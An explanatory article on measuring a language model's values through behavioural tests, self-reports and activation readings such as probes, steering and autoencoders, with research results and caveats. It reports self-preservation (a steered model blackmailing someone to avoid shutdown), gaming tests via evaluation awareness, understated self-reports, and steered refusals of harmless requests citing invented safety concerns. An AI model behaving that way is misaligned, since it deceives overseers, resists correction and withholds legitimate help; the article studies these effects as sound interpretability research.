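# Readings of a language model's values from its activations, compared with its behaviour and self-reports

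## What are the three ways to find out what a model values?

A large language model is a program that a company trains on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trains further to answer questions and carry out tasks as a helpful assistant. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on such models. In the later training, developers try to give the model values such as honesty or an unwillingness to help with a crime. Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have in a document it calls a constitution. A model may not end up with the intended values, so developers need some way to measure the values it has.

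"Model values" here means what a model tends to favour or avoid across situations. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. It identifies values from what the model wrote and makes no claim about the model's inner nature. People disagree about what a value is beyond such patterns, but measurement can begin without settling that.

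Researchers can watch what a model does, ask it about itself, or examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. For example, they can test in each of these three ways whether a model prefers helping with a harmless task to helping with a harmful one.

### Watching what the model does

A behavioural test puts the model in a set situation and records what it does. Tests of preferences usually ask the model to choose between two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

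Thousands of such choices are hard to read directly, so researchers convert them into utilities. A utility is a number that expresses how strongly the model favours an option. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each option as slightly random: a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks option x over option y is then

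P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a gap of zero into 50 percent and a large positive gap into nearly 100 percent. Suppose a harmless task has a mean utility of 1 and a harmful task a mean of −1, each with a variance of 1. The gap of 2, divided by √2, is about 1.41, and Φ(1.41) is about 0.92. The model should pick the harmless task 92 times in 100. Fitting runs the calculation backwards: a program searches for the means and variances that make the observed choices most probable. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so a utility of 1 in one model does not mean the same as a utility of 1 in another.

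Researchers check whether the fitted utilities describe anything stable by using them to predict choices that were held back from the fitting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 94.4 percent across seven models and four subject areas, with a minimum of 88.9 percent. A single ranking therefore describes these choices well. However, the check covers only choices of the same kind, and a model could answer a questionnaire consistently but follow other priorities when carrying out tasks.

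It is also debatable how far answering such a question counts as behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly one of stated preference, since the model names the outcome it would prefer and its answer has no consequences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing behaviour by giving a model two tasks and having it choose which one to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks mixed real user requests, competition mathematics and requests for harmful help. The model was Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, in its default persona, which is the helpful-assistant character a model plays when no prompt assigns it another. Among the tasks with the most reliable scores, the three least preferred were all harmful. They asked how to bribe disgruntled employees into leaking information, how to advertise a herbal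 supplement falsely, and how to fake satisfied customers with deepfake videos. A comic story set in the television series *Outlander* was near the top, so by this test the model does prefer the harmless task.

Researchers can also study ordinary use instead of a set situation. Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 anonymised Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgement more than facts. Claude models then labelled the values expressed. They identified 3,307 distinct values, from "transparency" to "filial piety", and human reviewers judged 98.8 percent of the labels they checked to be accurate. The preference for harmless tasks appears here as refusal and pushback. Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0 percent of conversations, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's usage policy.

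A list of 3,307 values is too long for comparing one model with another. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* described a way to shorten it. The researchers merged the list by hand into 339 broader values and sampled 309,815 new conversations, in equal shares from three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. Dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique that finds which labels tend to occur together, then gave four axes:

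| One end | Other end | Average position of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Caution | Opus 4.7 furthest toward caution |
| Warmth | Rigour | Sonnet 4.6 furthest toward warmth |
| Depth | Brevity | Opus 4.7 toward depth, the other two toward brevity |
| Candour | Execution | Opus 4.7 toward candour, Opus 4.6 toward execution |

A conversation is closer to the warm end of the axis when Claude expresses more warmth-related values in it relative to rigour-related ones. Because users bring different requests, the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. After this adjustment, Claude still leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most toward rigour in English and Russian, so two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan in different languages could come away with different impressions of it.

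These effects are small. The largest lean of any model, Opus 4.7's toward caution, was 0.24 standard deviations, far less than the variation between conversations. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four axes together capture about 15 percent of the remaining variation in expressed values, not of the total. Anthropic takes some confidence from the match between the axes and how users and staff describe the models. But users and staff form their impressions from the same sort of text that the labelling tool processed, so the match supports the method only as a description of what Claude writes.

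### Asking the model

A self-report is what a model says about its own values, motives or likely behaviour. For example, one could ask the model whether it would rather help with a harmless task or a harmful one, or how often it would agree to each kind of request. Nearly any commercial assistant would probably name the harmless task, because developers train assistants to talk that way. The answer alone does not show whether the model would act on it.

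Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested a model's self-reports against its behaviour. They measured how often the model did something under varying conditions, then asked it to predict those rates. In one of their nine evaluations, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. The self-report is informative if the predicted rates rise and fall with the measured rates across subjects. They sometimes asked the model to state a rate, sometimes asked which of two situations would bring out more of the behaviour, and sometimes showed it the exact test items first. They also asked it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", because a correct answer about itself might reflect only what it has learned about AI assistants as a class.

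Developers also use longer interviews. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report released with the model), Anthropic ran about 50 automated interviews on each of 17 aspects of the model's situation. The interviewers varied their style and follow-up questions, and at the end the model rated its own sentiment on a seven-point scale. In 83 percent of the interviews, the model raised the concern that its self-reports were unreliable because they came from its training.

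### Reading the activations

An internal reading is an estimate of a model's values, beliefs or motives that researchers take from its activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and from earlier tokens, then adds the result back to the list. This running list is called the residual stream, and the numbers in it at a given layer and token are the activations. In Gemma-3-27B, the list has 5,376 numbers. Nobody can tell by looking at them whether the model favours a task, so every internal reading depends on a tool that turns them into a statement about the model.

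The simplest such tool is the linear probe:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. Researchers find w and b from labelled examples. Gilg and colleagues recorded the activation at the end of each of 4,000 task prompts, used the utility fitted from the model's choices as the label, and found the weights that best predicted utility from activation. Such a probe can then score a task that the model has never faced in a choice. On 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless rewrite on the same topic, the probe scored the harmless version an average of 4.52 points higher on its own scale. These results show only that the preference is decodable, meaning that some readout can recover it from the activations, whether or not the model uses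 it.

Steering tests whether a model uses a representation to produce its output. While the model runs, the researcher adds a chosen direction v, scaled by a strength c, to the activations h, so that h becomes h + c·v, and observes whether the output changes. If v represents "this task is favoured" and the model relies on it, adding v to the activations at the tokens that describe one task should make the model pick that task more often. A representation is causally used if changing it changes the output in the predicted way.

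Unlike probes and steering vectors, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. It learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card, for instance, describes features labelled "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle".

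The newest of these tools produces ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs, the natural language autoencoder or NLA, from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go in its prompt, and writes a description of up to a few hundred tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to rebuild the original activation. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ:

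L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to reduce the reconstruction error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training rewards those that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately, so the verbaliser becomes more likely to write similar ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the error from always guessing the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructions from text missed between a fifth and two fifths of the variance.

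The loss gives the same reward to any string of tokens that lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation, whether or not the text is true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers prevented this mainly by first training both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of many text snippets. They acknowledge that this puts unknown biases into the descriptions. The finished NLAs still make false statements about the input at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. Claims about a text's theme are right more often than claims about its details, and claims that recur over several tokens are right more often than one-off claims. Both patterns come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check, but no comparable check exists for claims about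 what the model is thinking.

### Why look inside at all?

The main argument for internal readings is that behavioural tests and self-reports can both fail without the failure being visible. A behavioural test shows how a model acts when someone is testing it. Claude models sometimes write that a scenario looks staged, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a model might recognise this without writing it down. This recognition, stated or not, is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass the test and still behave badly in use. Self-reports can be biased. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models about harmful behaviours, the models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly asked for its self-reports to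 be checked against evidence of its internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that, because training rewards the verbaliser for describing the activation fully, it may disclose what the model under study would conceal.

Sceptics reply that an internal reading is itself an inference. The activations are facts about a computation, but "this model favours harmless tasks" is a conclusion someone draws from them, and each tool can introduce errors. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on the model's choices, so it began as a summary of behaviour and could have picked up whatever was misleading in that behaviour. The name of an SAE feature is an interpretation. When the "fake smiles" feature became active, Mythos Preview was writing about not wanting to perform emotions it did not feel, and Anthropic concluded that such features did not obviously show anything beyond the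 literal content of the text. A verbaliser is a full language model, so its output could in principle include guesses about things that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they cannot check their readings of evaluation awareness against the truth, because a model's actual beliefs are unobservable. They could check whether the readings moved in the expected direction when they made a test more or less realistic.

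Psychologists measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and their concept of validity applies here. A measure is valid to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of evidence for validity, including whether a score predicts later performance and whether it agrees with tests of similar things but not with tests of different things. A probe that gave harmful requests low scores merely because they contain words like "bribe" would fail on the last point, however well it sorted the requests. Validity also does not carry over from one subject to another. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that a questionnaire that works for people does not stay valid just because a language model can give plausible answers to it.

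Incremental validity is how much a measure improves prediction beyond what measures that are easier to obtain already give. Suppose a judge who only reads the conversation can predict 85 percent of a model's choices, and a judge who also has the probe's score can predict 86 percent. The probe adds only one percentage point, even though it might be highly accurate by itself. This standard is demanding for internal readings because much of what an activation encodes is also in the text that produced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests of whether NLA descriptions recover known information, and scores improved during training. They note that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all five.

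## If a value is represented inside a model, does it drive what the model does?

In one sense the answer is trivially yes, because a model computes its next token from its activations and nothing else. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the last step of the computation as

logits = W · LN(r)

Here r is the residual stream at the current token after the last layer, LN is a function that rescales it, and W is a fixed table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logits are one number per token, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. If two texts led to exactly the same r, the model would assign the same next-token probabilities after both. The same is true at an earlier layer if the two texts' activations match at every token so far. If a model's values affect its next token, they do so through these activations.

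A probe discards most of the information in a model's activations. The probe that Gilg and colleagues fitted to Gemma-3-27B reduces 5,376 numbers to a single score, so many different activations get the same score. The full set of numbers determines the model's output, but the part captured by the score may not influence it.

### A probe that predicts but does not control

Imagine a layer with only two numbers, t for topic and p for preference. The topic number is −1 if a request concerns crime and +1 if it does not. The preference number is +1 if the model favours the request and −1 if it does not. Later layers ignore t and accept the request whenever p is positive. A researcher who does not know this labels 100 requests as crime-related or not and fits a probe to the labels. The result is

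score = 1·t + 0·p

The researcher then predicts that the model will accept every request with a positive score.

| Request | t | p | Number of requests | Prediction | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | +1 | +1 | 45 | Accept | Accept |
| How to bribe an official | −1 | −1 | 45 | Refuse | Refuse |
| A crime scene for a novel | −1 | +1 | 5 | Refuse | Accept |
| A cruel message to a classmate | +1 | −1 | 5 | Accept | Refuse |

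The probe's predictions are 90 percent accurate only because t and p usually agree. If 100 new requests are split evenly between recipes and scenes in crime novels, the model accepts them all but the probe predicts 50 refusals, so its accuracy drops to 50 percent.

Steering along the probe's direction, which is (1, 0), also fails. Adding three times this direction to a bribery request moves its activation from (−1, −1) to (2, −1). The score rises from −1 to 2, but p is still −1 and the model still refuses. Adding a larger multiple would make no difference, because p would stay at −1. Adding twice the direction (0, 1) instead gives (−1, 1), and the model accepts.

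A probe fitted to the model's choices instead of the topic would find p in this tiny example, but it might not find the equivalent in a real model. The Gemma probe has more weights than training examples, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and some of them rely on numbers that correlate with the choice without causing it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the general problem with the example of refusal. A layer's activations may predict refusal because earlier layers encode some other concept that affects both. A good probe is therefore evidence that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it.

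Failed steering can also mislead, because a direction that is good for detecting a property may be poor for changing it. Suppose p still drives the choice, but the length of the request raises or lowers t and p together. The best probe then subtracts some of t from p to cancel the effect of length. When we steer along that probe's direction, part of the push changes t, which does not affect the choice. In general, the direction that best separates two classes is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between their average activations and Σ describes how activations vary within each class.

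Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between this one and plain Δμ in three open models. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction had the same side effect on unrelated text. The best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment). *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B for conflicting formatting instructions, such as JSON against plain text. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 when used for steering, and it caused refusals and repetition. An average of four separate probes scored above 0.65 in six of eight tests. If steering with a probe's direction does nothing, the researcher may have chosen the wrong vector.

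### How researchers came to separate the two

Early researchers on probes had a different worry, that a probe might learn a task by itself and reveal little about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For comparison, they invented a control task in which they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag every time the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag.

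A linear probe on ELMo's activations scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random tags. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high score on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags do not resemble language. Each word gets a single tag in this control task, so "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and the best possible probe would simply memorise the tags. Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

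Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property that a linear probe can find in its activations. They fitted a probe for the property, deleted the probe's directions from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then let the model continue from the altered activations, expecting its predictions to get worse if it relied on the property.

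Elazar and colleagues studied BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Probes could decode both fine-grained parts of speech (89.5 percent accuracy) and the starts of phrases (85.1 percent). Removing the part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1 to 12.3 percent, while removing the phrase-start information barely changed it (94.0 percent before, 94.2 after). Across six properties, they found no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much removing it lowered BERT's accuracy.

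Deleting any directions can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of random ones. Deleting the 585 directions for parts of speech cut accuracy to 12.3 percent, but deleting 585 random directions cut it to 56.5 percent, so only the difference is evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The result for phrase starts depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting, as it could in these runs. When the researchers hid the word, as BERT's training does, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries, or may use them mostly in earlier layers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that the deletion method also makes random changes to the activations, and that two newer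 methods are more targeted.

### Tests on whole directions

Amnesic probing dealt with grammar, but the same question arises for anything that might influence a decision. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, started from a finding in behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of a share they hold, and less once they have settled the loss. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was open or settled, and recorded the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, at layer 18. Using 756 pairs, they subtracted the average activation for open outcomes from the average for settled ones. The resulting direction correctly ordered 91 percent of another 756 pairs, so the distinction was clearly decodable.

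They then steered the model along this direction while it answered 648 prompts about gambling and investment, each asking for a stake from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5. If the model based its stakes on the distinction, pushing toward "settled" and pushing toward "open" should have had opposite effects. But the pushes toward "settled" raised the average stake by 7 to 15 francs, and the push toward "open" raised it by 12. The median change was zero every time. The size of a pair's difference in activations was also almost uncorrelated with its difference in stakes (0.07) or risk (0.001).

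Walsh and Barkett rightly limit their conclusion to this set-up. They steered at only one layer and only at the last token. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found factual concepts in another Gemma model that could be decoded at layer 15, where steering had no effect, but could be steered at layer 22. Walsh and Barkett's steering may also have been too weak. Its strength ranged from 50 to 150, while open and settled versions of the gambling and investment prompts differed by 137 on average, if both figures are on the same scale. The experiment does show that a distinction can be easy to decode at a layer even though steering it there does not change the decision it seems relevant to.

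An opinion on a contested question is closer to a value. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, gave six models 220 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt, and made each model pick a side. Then, in new conversations, a user either leaned toward one side and asked for help thinking the question through, or asked for the best argument for a given side. In the three open-weight models, a probe could detect whether the side in the prompt matched the model's own pick. One of these models, Ministral 14B, followed the user's political lean almost perfectly, so its answers barely showed which side it had picked. The probe still identified that side with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53.

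Steering reversed the replies of two of the three models when Pradhan and colleagues pushed the activations away from the model's own side while it helped the user think. On a scale from −4 to +4, Qwen3.8-27B's replies went from an average of 1.29 in favour of the model's side to 1.76 against it. Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse Glimmer 30B's barely moved. Random pushes of the same size caused no reversals. The full push was three times the natural gap between agreement and disagreement, and it garbled about half of Ministral's replies. At half strength, 96 percent of the replies stayed intact and still moved in the same direction.

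The same push had little effect when the models were arguing for a side on request. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the models compute their own position in both tasks but use it only when giving advice. The evidence that they don't use it when arguing on request is weaker, because the push was toward the side the model was already defending at nearly full strength, which left the replies little room to change. Still, the experiment shows why we should ask whether a model uses a representation in a particular task, since it may do so when giving advice but not in a debating exercise.

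### Tests on parts of a direction

A probe's direction usually combines many features, and perhaps only some of them affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements and told it to respond deceptively with "True" or "False". They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at one layer into 16,384 features. They ranked these features once by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and once by how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the balance between "True" and "False".

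The rankings had little in common. Their top 100 features included only 12 of the same ones, though chance alone would give fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues then deleted groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped:

| Deleted features | Headline figure | Average of five runs, 23 features each |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 27% | 10.5% |
| High only in alignment with the probe | 6% | 5.9% |
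| Random | 1% | 1.0% |

The 27 percent result required 54 features. The gap also narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, features high in both rankings flipped 12.2 percent of answers, compared with 8.5 percent for those aligned only with the probe. Features high in both rankings had the larger effect each time, but the headline figures overstate the difference.

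Deleting the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1 percent of answers, so the probe as a whole did affect the output. The features most closely aligned with it aren't necessarily responsible, because a feature can point the same way as the probe and yet rarely be active on the statements in question. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by activity as well as alignment, those features flipped 17.6 percent of answers, compared with 6.1 percent for the 16 most closely aligned. The study covers one model, one layer and one task, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

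Features can also look alike and do different things. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes two features in a Claude model that were both active on the word "green" and both promoted green-related words in the output. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass in one word, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for writing colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. A feature that has no effect on one prompt may therefore affect the answer to another.

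Anthropic found the same kind of difference among features related to desperation. It tested them in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which the assistant could use as blackmail to prevent the shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the desperation features made it blackmail the person, while strengthening the others had no effect. The feature that caused blackmail was connected to later features about acting out of desperation, and the others were connected to features about discussing it. Strengthening this feature can therefore produce blackmail, but the experiment does not establish that the feature was influencing Haiku's normal refusals, or that desperation would be the cause if another model chose blackmail without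 steering.

To test whether the feature that affects an answer can be identified before suppressing it, Anthropic assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that most activated each feature. When it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to, the score improved to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the near-random score from passages alone casts doubt on any reading that depends on feature names, because researchers usually name features from those same passages.

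### What interventions can miss

Probes cannot settle whether a model uses a representation, so researchers need to know how far they can trust deletion and steering. Deleting something important may have little effect, because other parts of the model can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another attention layer increased its effect. Rushing and Nanda illustrate how to measure this compensation. If a component adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but deleting it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. In their experiments, the amount of compensation varied widely from one text to another and sometimes exceeded the deleted component's contribution.

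Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler account. They gradually weakened a signal, rather than deleting it outright, while four models judged statements true or false. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded almost linearly, and 52 of these worked against the signal. These 52 were already opposing the signal in the untouched model, so weakening it also weakened their opposition, and no backup had to switch on. The responses stayed near-linear only while the signal was within its natural range.

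Models can also store the same information in several places, so a representation can be enough to change an output without being necessary for it. When Pradhan and colleagues deleted the direction for agreement instead of pushing along it, the advice did not change. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) similarly found that adding a direction for a language reliably changes the language a model writes in, but deleting that direction does not completely remove the language.

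Steering a model by changing its activations can produce effects that would never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common intervention methods shift activations away from those the model naturally produces. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but if it triggers a computation that is normally idle, the output may change as the researcher predicted, but not for the reason they proposed.

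*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen even when researchers copy activations from one real text to another. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first varies from text to text, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the output if it varied, but it is always 0. Text A has activation (1, 0) and text B has (−1, 0). A researcher copies from B to A only the part that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the texts is (−2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (−1, −1), so A becomes (0, −1). The second number is now −1, which no real text produces, and the output changes. The diagonal direction therefore appears to carry information that the model uses, although neither number affects the output when the model runs normally. Checking the size of the edit would not reveal the error, because its length is about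 1.4, which is less than the natural difference of 2. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes this point about learned interventions in general, whose edits are never longer than the natural difference.

Even a clean intervention may not show what a representation does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the job it does). They draw a parallel with zebra finches, which stop singing properly when one brain region is suddenly silenced but recover after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing impairs their singing partly because it disrupts other regions.

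Hu and colleagues propose five principles for explaining how a network works, including this distinction between information that is present and information that the network uses. Researchers should also leave open whether the right unit of explanation is a neuron, a feature or a larger pattern, work out how the components' roles fit together, and check which parts of the explanation still hold when the conditions or the model change. All five principles rest on the warning that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.

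The truth probe shows why a feature's role matters. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted 16 features that ranked high in both lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model became more likely to answer "False" whether or not that was correct, rather than consistently more honest or more deceptive. Someone who saw only that the answers changed might have mistaken these for honesty features.

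Value representations can also overlap. *Value Entanglement* (2026) identified separate directions for morality, grammar and economic value in several open models. Deleting a direction changed the ratings it was expected to change, but deleting the morality direction also changed the models' ratings of grammar and economic value, bringing them closer to human ratings. The models therefore use the morality direction to judge more than morality.

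Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a representation's role by stating the proposed role in advance and working out which effects should follow and which should not. If a direction represents honesty, strengthening it should make a model more truthful on many subjects without making it generally more likely to say "False". Steering experiments on preferences and emotions have met part of this standard by moving choices in the predicted direction. A stricter test is whether a reading can predict what the model would do if the situation were different.

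## Can a model's preferences be read from its activations?

The preferences of at least two open models can largely be read from their activations. Gilg and colleagues fitted one probe to Gemma-3-27B and another to Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B. They used the probes to score tasks left out of the fitting, then compared those scores with utilities from a separate round of choices. The correlation was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

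A probe could score well here just by learning which topics a model likes. To test for this, the researchers sorted the tasks into 14 topics, fitted a probe on 13 of them and tested it on the one left out. The correlations fell only to 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen, so the probes had learned something that carries over from topics such as fiction and coding to others such as mathematics.

### Content or preference?

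The probe might still be detecting what a task is like rather than how much the model favours it. Gilg and colleagues distinguish descriptive representations, such as a person representing ice cream as cold, from evaluative ones, such as representing it as good.

They measured how well a task's description alone predicts a model's preferences by using a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a list of numbers summarising its content. They fitted a probe to these numbers, using Gemma's or Qwen's utilities as labels. The encoder has no access to what happens inside Gemma, so its probe's predictions must come from the text and from general patterns in how people talk about such tasks. Probes on the models' own activations predicted the utilities better, and their lead was larger on unseen topics.

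The apparent size of the lead depends on the encoder. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, used a very small one, which reached a correlation of only 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's activations. After a commenter objected that such a small encoder was not a fair baseline, the author agreed and tried a much bigger one. It nearly matched the 0.63 reached by a probe on the base version of Gemma, which has had no assistant training. The text of a task is therefore a fairly good predictor of whether Gemma will choose it.

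The probe's remaining advantage on the finished assistant over the base version may also have a mundane explanation, which the author acknowledged in the same exchange. Assistant training may teach a model to gather information about the request at the token where the researchers take their reading. A probe at that token would then improve even if the model evaluated nothing.

### Changing the choice

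Steering gives stronger evidence. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, added the probe's direction, which they call the preference vector, to the activations at one task's tokens, and subtracted it at the other's. At a strength of 6 percent of the average length of the activations at that layer, Gemma chose the task with the added vector with a probability of about 0.99. When they reversed the signs, the probability of choosing that same task was about 0.01. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The change in probability was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and about half as large when they steered only one of the two tasks.

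The researchers chose 6 percent after inspecting the results. They first tried strengths up to 5 percent on 50 pairs of tasks, then extended the range after seeing the results on the 150 pairs used for evaluation, so they describe the range as exploratory. The results with random directions make it unlikely that this choice produced the effect, but 0.01 and 0.99 may be more extreme than the values a range fixed in advance would have given.

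The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Steering worked between layers 17 and 26, and best at 23, while the probe predicted utilities best at around layer 32. The earlier report used a direction fitted at layer 31 and shifted choices by only about 17 percent, even though it tested pairs on which Gemma was already undecided. The difference in layer may explain much of that weaker result.

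The preference vector barely steers Qwen. A pilot on ten pairs of tasks tried six layers, and the largest swing was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger pushes did not help. The reason may be that Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Gilg and colleagues note that other researchers have found such models hard to steer with a single direction. Qwen's probe is more accurate than Gemma's, but there is no good evidence yet that the direction affects Qwen's choices.

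Even in Gemma, 98 to 99 percent of choices stayed the same when the researchers deleted the preference vector from the activations, including at layer 23. The researchers suggest that the computation is spread over many other directions, or that deleting one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with their control, in which deleting a single random direction changed between 3 and 25 percent of choices.

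Outside the choice test, the direction behaves like a general judgement of good or bad. Pushing it up at 5 percent strength raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent. Pushing it down made Gemma refuse harmless requests and cite invented safety concerns. In another test, Gemma had to help with a long business document that contained either an ethical problem, such as an executive tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, or a routine detail in the same place. When the researchers pushed the direction down at the tokens of the routine detail, Gemma raised an ethical objection 49 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when they pushed it down at a neutral passage elsewhere.

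### Whose preferences does the probe measure?

If the probe measures how much a model favours a task, its score should change when the model's preferences change. Gilg and colleagues first tried prompts such as "You adore cheese". For tasks about cheese, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose them. The probe could simply have been matching words, so they also used tasks that combined appealing and unappealing features, such as a mathematics problem about cheese for a model told to hate cheese. The correlation was still 0.86. In a third version, they gave Gemma a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about its interests. The task that matched the interest scored highest of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons.

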